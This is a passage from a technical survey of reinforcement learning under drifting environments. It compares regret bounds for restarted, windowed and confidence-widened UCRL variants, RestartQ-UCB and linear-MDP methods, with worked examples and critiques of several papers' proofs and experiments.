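A learner needs about 1/ε² observations to distinguish a gap of ε from noise. If a batch has Δ steps and ε is about 1/√Δ, the batch ends about when the learner could have identified the good arm. The learner therefore loses about εΔ = √Δ per batch, or T/√Δ in total. There are T/Δ batches and each switch uses ε of the budget, so the batches must satisfy εT/Δ ≤ B. The shortest batches that satisfy this limit have Δ = (T/B)^(2/3) steps, the same length as the best window. In the example, that means 464 batches of 2,154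 steps with a gap of 0.0215, which together use a budget of 10.

The order of this bound is correct, but the constant in the 2014 proof is wrong. The last step subtracts √(log 4/3) from 1/2 to get a remainder above 1/8, which holds for base-10 logarithms. The argument requires natural logarithms, which make the remainder negative. Making the batches a quarter as long repairs the proof and gives a constant of about 0.09. With this constant and two arms, no learner can guarantee a regret below about 2,500 in the example.

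The hard case spreads the budget B over hundreds of small changes, each barely large enough to matter. A few large jumps are easier to handle. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) gives the best possible rate for bandits and episodic MDPs as the smaller of √(LT) and B^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √T, where L is the number of stationary stretches, up to logarithms and factors for the size of the problem. Ten jumps of size 1 use a budget of 10 but create only 11 stretches. With T = 1,000,000, √(LT) is then about 3,300, while B^(1/3)·T^(2/3) is about 21,500.

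Less noise also lowers regret, but only up to a point. Zhang considers a bandit with noiseless rewards. One pull reveals an arm's current mean, but the learner must keep checking the other arms in case one has improved. Suppose it tries all A arms once every H steps and otherwise plays the arm that was best at the last check. Checking adds about AT/H to the regret and stale information adds at most 2HB, so the best H is √(AT/(2B)). With two arms, T = 1,000,000 and B = 10, the learner checks every 317 steps and its regret is at most about 12,650. This bound grows as √T, so a run 100 times as long has a bound 10 times as large, compared with about 22 times under the noisy rate.

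When the budget is very small, the noise-free learner can reduce regret further by trying every arm once and then permanently dropping any arm that is more than 2B behind the best, because the two means can approach each other by at most 2B. Checking one of the remaining arms adds at most 4B of regret. With B = 0.01, the regret falls to order B√(AT), or about 14 in the two-armed example. Zhang extends the idea to noisy rewards, where the learner first measures the arms for some time. Because the learner never retries dropped arms, the reduction in regret depends entirely on the budget being correct.

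### Constant drift

The rate B^(1/3)·T^(2/3) grows more slowly than T, so for a fixed budget the average loss per step falls towards zero as the run gets longer. But a fixed budget over a longer run means slower drift on average. A system that changes by ρ at every step has a budget of B = ρT, and the rate becomes

(ρT)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) = ρ^(1/3)·T.

Regret is then proportional to T, and the best window, ρ^(−2/3), no longer depends on the length of the run.

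| Drift per step, ρ | Best window | Regret per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 0.000001 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 0.000000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |

Halving the loss per step requires drift that is eight times slower. The lower bound has the same form, so no algorithm can avoid the linear growth in regret in the worst case. Gerogiannis and colleagues conclude that under continuous gradual change, regret can grow more slowly than T only if the environment settles down over time.

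Linear regret can still be acceptable, since a useful system may be worth running even with a permanent loss of 1%. The formula can also greatly overestimate the loss. In the machine example, a failure probability that moves up or down by 0.001 at every step has a drift rate of 0.002 in the L1 norm, and the formula gives a loss of 0.126 per step before any constants. But while that probability stays between 0.10 and 0.20, choosing the worse of the two policies never loses more than 0.064 per step on average, so even an operator who ignored the drift would do better than the formula suggests.

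### Variation-aware UCRL

In an MDP, the learner must estimate transition probabilities as well as rewards. Variation-aware UCRL, by Ortner and colleagues, adapts UCRL, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer developed for MDPs without drift. UCRL counts the observed transitions and builds a set of MDPs consistent with them. It then follows the policy that achieves the highest average reward possible in any MDP in the set. This optimistic choice either earns the reward the learner hoped for or produces data that shrink the set. UCRL computes a new policy whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled.

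Under drift, the observed frequencies are averages over kernels from different times. Such an average can differ from the current kernel by as much as the variation since the data began, even with unlimited data. Ortner and colleagues therefore widen the confidence sets. With N observations of action a in state s, a row p̃ of a plausible kernel has to satisfy

‖p̃(·|s,a) − p̂(·|s,a)‖₁ ≤ V_p + √(8S·log(8SAt³/δ)/N),

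where p̂ is the observed frequency, V_p the transition variation and δ the permitted probability that the guarantee fails. The square root is the usual allowance for sampling error. A similar condition adds the reward variation V_r to the confidence intervals for rewards. With high probability the widened set contains the true MDP of every step, so the optimistic estimate is never too low.

Widening alone isn't enough, because without restarts the entire variation adds to the regret bound at every step. This gives the bound a term of 2T(V_r + D·V_p), which exceeds T once V_r + D·V_p is more than 1/2. To limit this term, the algorithm runs in phases and erases all data between them. Phase i lasts i²/V² steps, rounded up, where V = V_r + V_p is the total variation over the run.

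Each phase has the same two sources of regret as the basic trade-off. A phase of length θ with variation V_i adds regret of about √θ from sampling error and V_i·θ from stale data, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the MDP. Because the phases grow gradually, the learner does not need T as an input. With V = 10, the first ten phases last one step each and phase 100 lasts 100 steps. After a million steps, the learner is in about phase 669, which lasts about 4,500 steps, roughly twice the balanced window.

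Summing over all phases gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ 74·V^(1/3)·T^(2/3)·D·S·√(A·log(16S²AT⁵/δ)).

The regret bound depends on V and T in the same way as the bandit lower bound, but for practical horizons the constants affect its value more than the exponents do. The next table gives the bound's value for a small MDP with 10 states, 4 actions, diameter 10, V = 1 and δ = 0.05.

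| Steps T | Bound divided by T |
|---|---|
| 10^6 | 1,330 |
| 10^9 | 159 |
| 10^12 | 18 |
| 10^16 | 0.96 |

Since regret over T steps can hardly exceed T, the bound guarantees nothing until T reaches about 9 × 10^15. At a million steps per second, that would take about 280 years. The algorithm may still perform well on shorter runs.

The theorem also requires the learner to know the true variation within each phase, because it widens its confidence sets by that amount. The learner can use upper bounds on these variations instead, but they then replace the true values in the regret bound. A learner that knows only the total V and uses it in every phase gets a stale-data term of order D·V·T, which is no better than the bound without restarts.

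Ortner and colleagues also analyse a version that does not widen the sets and uses only the total V to schedule the phases. Its bound replaces D with a larger diameter, taken over all the MDPs that can result from mixing data from different times. This diameter can be infinite. Suppose action a moves the system between two states while action b leaves it in place, and the two actions later swap roles. If the learner tried b only before the swap and a only after it, then in its data neither action ever moves the system.

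A similar bound uses the number of changes instead of their total size. For an MDP with at most L abrupt changes, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer proved earlier that restarted UCRL has a regret bound with (L + 1)^(1/3) in place of V^(1/3) and a constant of 65. The two bounds have the same order when each change is large. If the MDP changes at every step, however slightly, L + 1 equals T and the older bound exceeds T.

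### RestartQ-UCB

*Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) removed the need to know the variation in each phase for episodic problems. Its algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, is model-free, meaning it does not estimate transition probabilities. It keeps a table of Q-values, each estimating the total reward for the rest of the episode after taking a given action in a given state at a given step.

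The algorithm divides the run into epochs of equal length. At the start of each epoch, it resets every Q-value to the highest total reward still possible, so untried actions look attractive. It always takes the action with the highest Q-value. As data arrive, it lowers the values using recent samples plus a bonus for sampling error, and it never raises them within an epoch.

With S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and T steps in total, the number of epochs is

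B^(2/3)·T^(1/3)/(SAH²)^(1/3).

Here B sums the changes from one episode to the next over all steps of the episode. With S = 10, A = 4, H = 10, B = 10 and a million steps, the algorithm uses 29 epochs of about 3,400 episodes each.

The first version of RestartQ-UCB adds a second bonus for the drift within each epoch, which again requires knowing that drift. But the bonus is the same for every state and action, so it barely affects which action looks best, and Mao and colleagues proved that the algorithm can leave it out. Without it, the Q-values may be slightly too low, but the loss has the same order as the loss from drift. The learner still needs the total budget to set the number of epochs.

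The basic version has regret of order (SAB)^(1/3)·H^(5/3)·T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. A refined version uses the observed variance to tighten the bonus, which reduces H^(5/3) to H. This improvement requires very long runs, because the refined algorithm fixes a reference value for a state only after c·SAH⁶·log(2/δ) visits, where c is a large constant. In the example, SAH⁶ alone is 40 million, far more than the total number of steps.

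Mao and colleagues also proved the first lower bounds for drifting MDPs. As in the bandit proof, they divide the run into segments, each a hard learning problem that provides no information about the next. Only the transition probabilities change, so drifting dynamics alone can force this regret. The table omits constants and logarithms.

| Setting | Best bound described here | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
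| Bandit with K arms | (KB)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | (KB)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) |
| Average reward, diameter D | DS√A·B^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | (SAD²B)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) |
| Episodes of H steps | H·(SAB)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | (SAH²B)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) |

For episodic problems, the upper and lower bounds differ only by a factor of H^(1/3), or about 2 for episodes of 10 steps. Mao and colleagues conjecture that the lower bound can be raised. The gap is wider for average reward. With 10 states, 4 actions and diameter 10, the factor in front of B^(1/3)·T^(2/3) is 200 in the upper bound and 16 in the lower bound, not counting the upper bound's constant of 74 and its logarithm.

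Mao and colleagues tested RestartQ-UCB in simulations on the Bidirectional Diabolical Combination Lock, a task designed to be hard to explore. When the task changed abruptly, RestartQ-UCB collected 1.36 times as much reward as the same algorithm without restarts and 2.52 times as much as a method that restarted but explored by occasionally choosing actions at random. In this task, careful exploration therefore increased reward more than restarting did.

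### Restarting less, or only when necessary

A full restart can discard useful knowledge. Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025) criticize RestartQ-UCB for discarding everything it has learned, and for doing so on a fixed schedule even when its policy still works well. They propose three alternatives in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

A partial restart raises each Q-value only as far as the drift could have raised the true value. Nonaka and colleagues proved that the optimal Q-value changes by at most B_r + ½·B_p·Q_max, where Q_max is the largest optimal value at later steps. Suppose an episode has 5 steps but can yield at most 1 unit of reward. If the transitions may have drifted by 0.4 while the rewards stayed fixed, a partial restart raises a learned value of 0.6 to 0.8, while a full restart would raise it to as much as 5. The learner needs far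 fewer episodes to correct the smaller overestimate.

An adaptive restart happens only when it seems likely to pay off. The algorithm measures how many episodes it needs to learn a good policy and treats that number as one period. It records the reward r_L from the initial learning period, the best reward r_B in any period so far, and the current reward r_C. With n periods left, it restarts if

n·r_C < r_L + (n − 1)·r_B.

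For example, let r_L = 20 and r_B = 100. With ten periods left, the algorithm restarts if the current reward falls below 92. With two periods left, it restarts only if the reward falls below 60, because little time remains to benefit from relearning. Other methods restart when a statistical test detects a change.

A selective restart adjusts only the table entries on the path that led to a state and action whose estimated value the algorithm has just re-examined. The size of the adjustment is a heuristic without a proof.

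Nonaka and colleagues tested these methods in two small environments, with five runs per test. The first, RandomMDP, has 5 states, 5 actions and 5-step episodes, and it changes gradually from one randomly generated MDP to another. The second, the combination lock, has one version that changes gradually and another that changes abruptly every 1,001 episodes.

| Method | Environment | Reduction in dynamic regret relative to RestartQ-UCB |
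|---|---|---|
| Adaptive and partial restarts | RandomMDP | 74% |
| Adaptive and partial restarts | Combination lock, abrupt changes | 45% |
| Selective restarts with RandomizedQ | Combination lock, abrupt changes | 91% |

The 91% figure combines the effect of selective restarts with that of a different learning algorithm, RandomizedQ, which updates its values more often. The baselines did not include RandomizedQ without restarts, so the two effects cannot be separated. The selective method's advantage also began to shrink after several thousand episodes. The comparison of adaptive and partial restarts with RestartQ-UCB is cleaner because the learner is the same.

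None of these results comes with a regret guarantee. To get the best performance from RestartQ-UCB, Nonaka and colleagues set δ to 2, although it is supposed to be a probability. This makes log(2/δ) zero and removes the exploration bonus, so the algorithm explores only because its initial values are high. They acknowledge that this breaks the proofs. The algorithm did best without the bonuses, which suggests that they were much too cautious for these environments.

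Partial restarts also require the variation budget, and overestimating it makes them almost the same as full restarts. Adaptive restarts don't require the budget, but they can miss changes that do not reduce the current reward, such as an improvement in an action the agent no longer tries. The lower bound for bandits relies on such hidden improvements. Nonaka and colleagues expect adaptive restarts to do worse than scheduled ones in some environments, and suggest adding occasional scheduled restarts as a safeguard.

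### The computing cost of updating

Restarts also have a computational justification. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) asked how long it takes to correct the solution of an MDP after a minimal change. Their setting involves no learning. The algorithm has already solved an episodic MDP and receives a change to a single row of the kernel, which moves some probability from one next state to another. It must then update its estimate of the optimal value.

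They proved that, in the worst case, the average time per update must be nearly proportional to S·A·H, the number of rows in the kernel. This holds even if the estimate only has to distinguish an optimal value above H/4 from one below H/100. The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, an unproved but widely accepted conjecture that no algorithm for logical satisfiability is much faster than trying every assignment.

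The proof reduces a set-containment problem to a drifting MDP. The problem is to decide, given two collections of n sets, whether some set in the second lies within a set in the first. Under the hypothesis, this takes about n² time. Papadimitriou and Peng encode the first collection in the kernel, where each set is a row that leads to a random element of that set. They then present the second collection's sets one at a time by changing which elements lead to a reward. After each change, the optimal value is enough to determine whether the current set lies within a set from the first collection. Fast updates would therefore solve the set problem faster than the hypothesis allows.

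In these hard cases each row has few possible next states, so solving the whole MDP again also takes time roughly proportional to S·A·H. Updating therefore saves little time compared with starting over. Papadimitriou and Peng suggest that the agent explore further after each change and restart from scratch when this brings diminishing benefits.

Adding a new action is much easier. An extra action can never lower the optimal value, so the algorithm can postpone small corrections. The average time per new action is about H⁵/ε³ for an error of at most ε, regardless of the number of states. With H = 10 and ε = 1, that is on the order of 100,000 operations.

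Gerogiannis and colleagues cite the hardness result as a reason to prefer restarts to continuous adaptation. The result supports that preference only in part, because it concerns the time needed to recompute a solution, not the value of old data. A learner could re-solve its model from scratch after every change and still keep all observations of rows that have not changed.

The hard cases also involve large changes. When the proof alters which elements lead to a reward, it moves all of a row's probability to a different state, an L1 change of 2, the largest possible. A learner that faced such changes at a steady rate would have linear regret anyway. Under a small budget, many of the learner's updates are unnecessary. With rewards between 0 and 1, a total transition drift of B_p changes the optimal value of an episode by at most H·B_p, so the old estimate remains accurate to within ε as long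 as B_p is below ε/H.

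## Why can a sliding window fail when transitions drift?

A sliding window can be extended from bandits to MDPs by running UCRL on only the last W steps of data. In a bandit, the window works because the average of an arm's rewards within it differs from the arm's current mean, apart from noise, by at most the variation within the window. The same is true of each row of a transition kernel, but moving between two states can depend on many rows at once. The learner's movements determine when it samples each row, so one row of the estimate may come from an early kernel and another from a late one. The resulting model can resemble none of the MDPs that the learner has faced, and moving between states can be far harder in this model than in any of them.

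### A sliding window for abrupt changes

*A Sliding-Window Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrarily Changing Rewards* (Gajane, Ortner and Auer, 2018) applies a window to piecewise stationary MDPs. Its algorithm, SW-UCRL, works in episodes, which are stretches of steps under one policy, and the task does not reset between them. Before each episode, SW-UCRL estimates the MDP from the last W steps and computes an optimistic policy. The episode ends once the learner has visited some state-action pair as many times during the episode as in the W steps before it.

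With L changes, the regret is at most

2LW + 66.12·⌈T/√W⌉·D·S·√(A·log(T/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term gives up 2W steps for every change. Gajane and colleagues justify it by arguing that a change affects only the episode in which it occurs and the next one. That is not quite right, because several short episodes can begin while old data are still in the window. But the last of them begins less than W steps after the change and lasts at most W steps, so 2W is still enough.

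The best window gives a bound of 38.94·(L·D²·S²·A·log(T/δ))^(1/3)·T^(2/3). This bound grows more slowly with D, S and A than the one for restarted UCRL, but its constants are again large. With 10 states, 4 actions, diameter 10, ten changes and δ = 0.05, it falls below T only after about 7 × 10^11 steps.

Gajane and colleagues also tested SW-UCRL on 1,000 random problems with 5 states, 3 actions and 100,000 steps. It had lower average regret than two versions of restarted UCRL, both when the MDP changed twice and when it changed four times. But it is unclear what window they used, because they say they computed it from the diameter estimate log_A S − 3, which is about −1.5 for these problems. With four changes, any diameter of 1 or more would give a window of at least 56,000 steps, more than twice the 25,000 steps between changes.

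The proof handles mixed data by assuming the worst possible regret at every step they affect. This works when changes are rare, but if the kernel drifts at every step, every window contains mixed data. Gajane and colleagues conjectured that a bound based on variation was possible, but expected the window to make it difficult to prove.

### Two MDPs that blend into a third

Cheung and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two MDPs, M¹ and M², that have the same two states. In each MDP, every action is deterministic and either keeps the agent in its current state or moves it to the other.

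| State and action | In M¹ | In M² |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, a₁ | Stay | Move to state 2 |
| State 1, a₂ | Move to state 2 | Stay |
| State 2, b₁ | Stay | Move to state 1 |
| State 2, b₂ | Move to state 1 | Stay |

Both MDPs have diameter 1, because in each state one of the two actions always leads to the other state. In this example, the window covers 400 steps, and the environment switches between the two MDPs every 100 steps. The learner uses a₁ and b₂ for the first 200 steps, then a₂ and b₁ for the remaining 200.

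| Steps | Current MDP | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | M¹ | a₁ | Stays in state 1 |
| 101 | M² | a₁ | Moves to state 2 |
| 102–200 | M² | b₂ | Stays in state 2 |
| 201–300 | M¹ | b₁ | Stays in state 2 |
| 301 | M² | b₁ | Moves to state 1 |
| 302–400 | M² | a₂ | Stays in state 1 |

In these data, a₁ and b₁ each moved the system once in 101 attempts, and a₂ and b₂ each failed to move it in 99 attempts. The estimated MDP therefore has a diameter of 101. For a window of W steps, the diameter is W/4 + 1, while the variation is always 6 because there are three changes of size 2.

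Suppose that only state 2 gives a reward and that M¹ returns at step 401. A learner that plans with this estimate chooses a₁, which no longer moves the system, although a₂ would work at once. The estimate predicts about 100 failures of a₁ for each success, so a long run of failures gives the learner little reason to doubt it.

UCRL chooses an optimistic model from a confidence set, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The learner has tried each action about W/4 times, so the allowance for sampling error shrinks roughly as 1/√W. Cheung and colleagues proved that every model in the set has a diameter of at least order √(W/log W). The next table applies their confidence formula to the example with T = 1,000,000 and δ = 1/T.

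| Window W | True diameter | Diameter of the estimated MDP | Smallest diameter in the confidence set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 1,001 | 2.9 |
| 40,000 | 1 | 10,001 | 9.3 |
| 400,000 | 1 | 100,001 | 29 |

The standard analysis of UCRL multiplies every error in the transition probabilities by the smallest diameter, D. Sampling error therefore contributes a term of order D·S·√A·T/√W to the regret bound. If D is about √W, the √W factors cancel and the bound exceeds T.

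The example shows that the estimate and the standard proof can fail, but not that a windowed UCRL would have high regret, because Cheung and colleagues chose the learner's policies and the times of the changes to fit each other.

The problem is more extreme in Ortner and colleagues' example from the previous section, where two actions swap roles and the mixture has no route between the two states, s and s′.

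A learner that samples both states within one window must move between them at least once, so the window's data cannot match this mixture exactly in all four rows. But one recorded move gives a route in only one direction. If the actions swap roles once while the learner is in s and again while it is in s′, the learner can try both actions in both states without recording a way back. The estimated diameter is then infinite, although an optimistic planner that allows for sampling error can still assume a small chance of returning.

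### Confidence widening

Cheung and colleagues respond with SWUCRL2-CW, short for sliding-window UCRL2 with confidence widening. At the start of each episode, it counts the visits N to each state and action during the last W steps and computes the average reward and the observed transition frequencies p̂. Its set of plausible kernels contains every p with

‖p(·|s,a) − p̂(·|s,a)‖₁ ≤ 2√(2S·log(SAT/δ)/N) + η.

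The square-root term allows for sampling error, and η adds the same extra allowance for every state and action. The reward intervals do not include η.

Extended value iteration then finds an optimistic policy. It is the counterpart of the robust Bellman equation with the inner minimum replaced by a maximum:

u_{i+1}(s) = max_a [ r̃(s,a) + max_p Σ_{s′} p(s′)·u_i(s′) ].

Here r̃ is the highest plausible reward, and the inner maximum is reached by moving as much probability as the set permits to the most valuable next state. The calculation starts from u = 0 and stops when one more pass raises all values by nearly the same amount, which is the optimistic average reward.

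The learner follows the resulting policy until one of two things happens:

- The step number reaches a multiple of W, so no policy lasts more than W steps.
- The visits to some state and action during the episode equal the visits in the window before it, or reach one if there were none.

The clock rule forces regular updates, and the counting rule stops the algorithm from changing policy too often. Together they allow at most about S·A·(2 + log₂W) episodes in every W steps.

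Widening helps when every kernel in the window lies within η of the current one. Any average of these kernels is then also within η of the current kernel, so the widened set contains the current kernel with high probability. The current kernel has a diameter of at most D_max, so the regret during the episode depends on D_max rather than on the diameter of the mixture.

For example, suppose the working action in the two-state MDPs succeeds with probability 0.05 instead of 1. The true diameter is then 20, and each swap changes a row by 0.1. Without widening, estimates from a long window can make moving look almost impossible. Widening the set by η = 0.1 is always enough to include the current kernel.

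If the set does not contain the current kernel, some row has moved by more than η within the last W steps, which uses more than η of the budget. Episodes that start more than W steps apart have windows that do not overlap, so at most B_p/η of them can fail this way. Each such failure affects at most 2W steps, including all the episodes that begin in the next W steps. The total loss is therefore at most 2·B_p·W/η.

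The original two-state example belongs to this second case. The current kernel differs from the estimate by almost 2, so a small η is not enough to bring it into the set. The analysis treats the affected steps as lost and uses the variation budget to bound how many there are.

Unlike Variation-aware UCRL, which must know the variation in every phase, SWUCRL2-CW tolerates occasional failures and needs only the total budgets.

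### Where the exponent 3/4 comes from

The full regret bound for SWUCRL2-CW is, up to constants and logarithms,

B_p·W/η + B_r·W + √(SA)·T/√W + D_max·(B_p·W + S·√A·T/√W + T·η + S·A·T/W + √T).

The B·W and T/√W terms are the usual ones for stale data and sampling error. Widening adds B_p·W/η for the windows in which it fails and D_max·T·η for the extra optimism at every step. A larger η reduces the first added term and increases the second.

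Leaving out D_max, S and A, the terms that determine the rate are

BW/η + Tη + T/√W.

The first two terms are equal when η = √(BW/T), and each is then √(BWT). Setting this equal to the third term, T/√W, gives W = √(T/B) and η = (B/T)^(1/4). All three terms then equal B^(1/4)·T^(3/4).

With T = 1,000,000 and B = 10, the window is 316 steps and η is 0.056. Each term is about 56,000. For a bandit, the best window is 2,154 steps and each term is 21,500. The MDP learner uses a shorter window because longer windows contain more drift and so need more widening.

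With the other factors restored, Cheung and colleagues choose W = S^(2/3)·√A·√(T/B) and η = √(B_p·W/T), which gives regret of order

D_max·B^(1/4)·S^(2/3)·√A·T^(3/4).

For the two-state example with a budget of 6 and a million steps, the recommended window is about 920 steps and η is 0.074. The allowance for sampling error is about 1.4, far larger than η. Even the ordinary set contains a model with diameter 1.4. Mixing hardly affects the example at this window size.

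The conference version, *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020), uses a window three times as long and adds 1 to the budget in the formulas, which keeps the window finite when the budget is zero. If nothing drifts, setting W = T and η = 0 recovers the ordinary √T regret of UCRL.

### When the same action always works

Cheung and colleagues also give a condition under which the algorithm can set η to zero. For every pair of states s and s′, there must be an action that leads from s to s′ with probability at least ζ at every step of the run. The learner does not need to know ζ or which action it is.

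The condition works because averaging preserves such a route. If an action succeeds with probability at least ζ under every kernel in the window, it also does so under any mixture of them, so the mixture's diameter is at most 1/ζ. The two-state example fails the condition because, although there is always an action that moves the system, which action does so changes over time.

Both penalties from widening disappear, and only the usual trade-off between BW and T/√W remains. The best window is again proportional to (T/B)^(2/3), and the regret is of order (1/ζ)·(B + 1)^(1/3)·S^(2/3)·√A·T^(2/3).

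Cheung and colleagues apply this to a shop that sells one product and has room for S units. The state is the stock, and the action is the number of units to order, which arrive at once. Demand is random, its distribution drifts, and the shop loses any sale it cannot fill from stock. The costs are a fixed charge per order, a price per unit ordered, a holding cost for leftover stock and a penalty for each lost sale.

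Suppose that every level of demand from 0 to S always has probability at least ζ. If the shop fills its shelf, it then has probability at least ζ of ending with any given stock level s′, because that requires only a demand of S − s′. This holds whatever the current stock and however demand has drifted. In a shop with room for 9 units and ζ = 0.05, no mixture of past kernels has a diameter above 20.

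The shop also cannot calculate the penalty for lost sales, because once the shelf is empty it cannot see how many more units customers wanted. Cheung and colleagues use a method by Agrawal and Jia that adds the penalty rate times total demand to the reward. The unobserved demand cancels, so the new reward depends only on orders, sales and leftover stock. Since the shop's actions do not affect demand, the added term is the same for every policy and leaves the regret unchanged. The resulting regret bound is of order (1/ζ)·(B + 1)^(1/3)·S·T^(2/3).

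This condition is hard to satisfy in other settings. A robot on a large grid cannot reach every square in one step, so ζ would be zero even if the robot always moved reliably.

### A test that does not isolate widening

Cheung and colleagues tested SWUCRL2-CW on an MDP with two states and two actions over 5,000 steps, averaging 50 runs. The rewards and one transition probability followed sine and cosine waves, with a period of about 364 steps in the slow setting and 28 in the fast one. The baselines included ordinary UCRL2 and a version of it that restarted every 292 steps.

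SWUCRL2-CW collected at least 20% more reward than either alternative in three of the four combinations of slow and fast drift. When transitions drifted fast and rewards drifted slowly, the advantage was 12%. A variant called BORL, which tunes W and η without needing the variation budget as input, collected even more reward in three of the four combinations.

Cheung and colleagues credit confidence widening for the algorithm's robustness to drifting transitions, but their experiment cannot support this. One action always kept the agent in its current state, and the other moved it with a probability that stayed between 0.2 and 0.8. The environment therefore meets the condition for dropping widening, with ζ = 0.2. They also did not test the same algorithm without widening (η = 0).

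Widening may not have affected the chosen policies. For budgets this large, the theoretical window is at most about a dozen steps, or fewer than 40 under the conference version's formula. A state-action pair needs at least 74 visits before the sampling allowance falls below 2, the largest possible L1 distance. With fewer visits, the set already contains every possible kernel, so widening adds nothing. The gains more likely came from forgetting old rewards quickly.

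### Closing the gap between 3/4 and 2/3

*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) closed the gap in the exponent. Its method, MASTER, runs a standard algorithm such as UCRL and restarts it when tests detect a change. For average-reward MDPs, its regret is of order B^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √T if the learner knows either the budget or the largest diameter. The standard algorithm only has to work while the drift since its start is small, at most about 1/√t after t steps. Drift that small is no larger than the sampling error, so doubling the usual allowance for sampling error keeps the current kernel in the confidence set.

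A plain sliding window can reach the same rate without widening or a minimum transition probability if the proof uses a different threshold for giving up on a window. Let v be the transition variation within the window, so that every row of the mixed kernel is within v of the current one. Under the current kernel, the fastest policy for reaching a given state takes at most D_max steps on average, and each step reduces the expected remaining time by 1. The mixed kernel sends at most v/2 of the probability to different states, which adds at most D_max·v/2 to the expected remaining time, so the same policy still reduces it by at least 1 − D_max·v/2 per step.

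If v is at most 1/D_max, this reduction is at least 1/2, and the trip takes at most 2·D_max steps. The mixed MDP, which the ordinary confidence set contains with high probability, then has a diameter of at most 2·D_max. If v is larger, 2W steps are counted as lost, as before. That can happen in at most D_max·B_p separate windows, so the total loss is at most 2·D_max·B_p·W, the same order as a term already in the bound.

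The two terms with η disappear, and a window proportional to (T/B)^(2/3) gives regret of order D_max·B^(1/3)·S^(2/3)·√A·T^(2/3). Both mixed-MDP examples are correct, but they require variation above 1/D_max within one window, and a limited budget allows few such windows. The exponent 3/4 came from how the proof handled mixing and is not a limit of sliding windows.

The next table compares the rates for T = 1,000,000 and B = 10, leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the MDP.

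| Method | What the learner must know | Rate | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation-aware UCRL | Variation in every phase | B^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | 21,500 |
| SWUCRL2-CW | Total budget | B^(1/4)·T^(3/4) | 56,200 |
| Plain window, with the argument above | Total budget | B^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | 21,500 |
| MASTER with UCRL | Total budget or largest diameter | B^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √T | 22,500 |
| MASTER with UCRL and extra tuning | Neither | B^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √T + T^(3/4) | 54,200 |
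| NS-NAC | Total budget | B^(1/6)·T^(5/6) | 147,000 |

*Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (Jali, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent method, NS-NAC, which adjusts the policy directly through small gradient steps and restarts on a schedule. Such methods suit problems too large for a practical table of transitions, but the known guarantee for NS-NAC is much weaker.

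When changes are few and abrupt, √(LT) is the better rate, where L now counts the stationary stretches. MASTER achieves this rate if the learner knows L or the largest diameter. Wei and Luo point out that fixed windows and fixed restart schedules achieve at best L^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

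## Do the bounds hold in large or continuous state spaces?

The learning algorithms for MDPs described so far keep a table with an entry for every state and action, and their regret bounds grow with the number of states S. The bound for RestartQ-UCB, H·(SAB)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), falls below T only after about H³·SAB steps. A robot with ten sensors that each give one of ten readings has 10^10 states. With 4 actions, episodes of 10 steps and a variation budget of 10, the threshold is 4 × 10^14 steps, ignoring constants. In a continuous space, the learner may never visit the same state twice, so it can't learn from visit counts. The tabular lower bound also contains S, so a better tabular algorithm can't remove the dependence on the number of states.

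The alternative is to assume that a small number of parameters describes the dynamics in every state, and that only these parameters drift.

### Linear MDPs and their budget

In a linear MDP, a known function φ(s,a) describes each state and action by d numbers, called features. Rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them:

r_{k,h}(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀθ_{k,h} and p_{k,h}(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀμ_{k,h}(s′).

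Here k is the episode and h is the step within it. The features stay fixed, while θ and μ are unknown and can drift. In the simplest case, μ consists of d probability distributions, and the features give the proportions in which an action mixes them.

Suppose the operator of the factory machine can choose any speed x between gentle (0) and full (1), and that the failure probability rises linearly with x from 0.02 to 0.10. There are infinitely many actions but only three distributions, for gentle running, full speed and repair. A working machine at speed x has features (1 − x, x, 0). If the failure probability at full speed rises to 0.20, the probability at half speed rises from 0.06 to 0.11. Data from any speed above zero therefore help the learner detect the change.

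*Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes*, by Touati and Vincent, defines the budget as the sum of two path lengths over all episodes and steps. The reward part adds the Euclidean distances between successive values of θ. The transition part, as printed, adds the distances between successive values of μ(𝒮), the vector of masses that μ assigns to the whole state space 𝒮.

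The transition part of the definition, as printed, does not measure drift. In the machine example, each distribution has a total mass of 1 before and after any change, so the variation is always zero. The same happens in every linear MDP whose features span all d dimensions, because the total masses are fixed when probabilities must sum to 1. The resulting theorem would therefore guarantee low regret under unlimited transition drift, which the lower bounds rule out. Measuring the L1 change in each of the d components of μ, and then taking the Euclidean norm of those d numbers, fixes the definition, and the proof works with this change. The rise from 0.10 to 0.20 then adds 0.2 to the variation for each step of the episode at which it occurs.

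### Weighted least squares with an optimism bonus

Linearity also means that the Q-values of any policy are linear in the features, so the learner needs to estimate only d numbers for each step of the episode. Touati and Vincent's algorithm, OPT-WLSVI, estimates them by weighted least squares. It weights data from j episodes ago in proportion to η^j, with η slightly below 1, so old data gradually lose influence.

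Before each episode, the algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step h, it fits the weights w so that φᵀw predicts the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state. It then adds a bonus for uncertainty:

Q_h(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀw_h + β·√(φ(s,a)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ Σ̃ Σ⁻¹ φ(s,a)).

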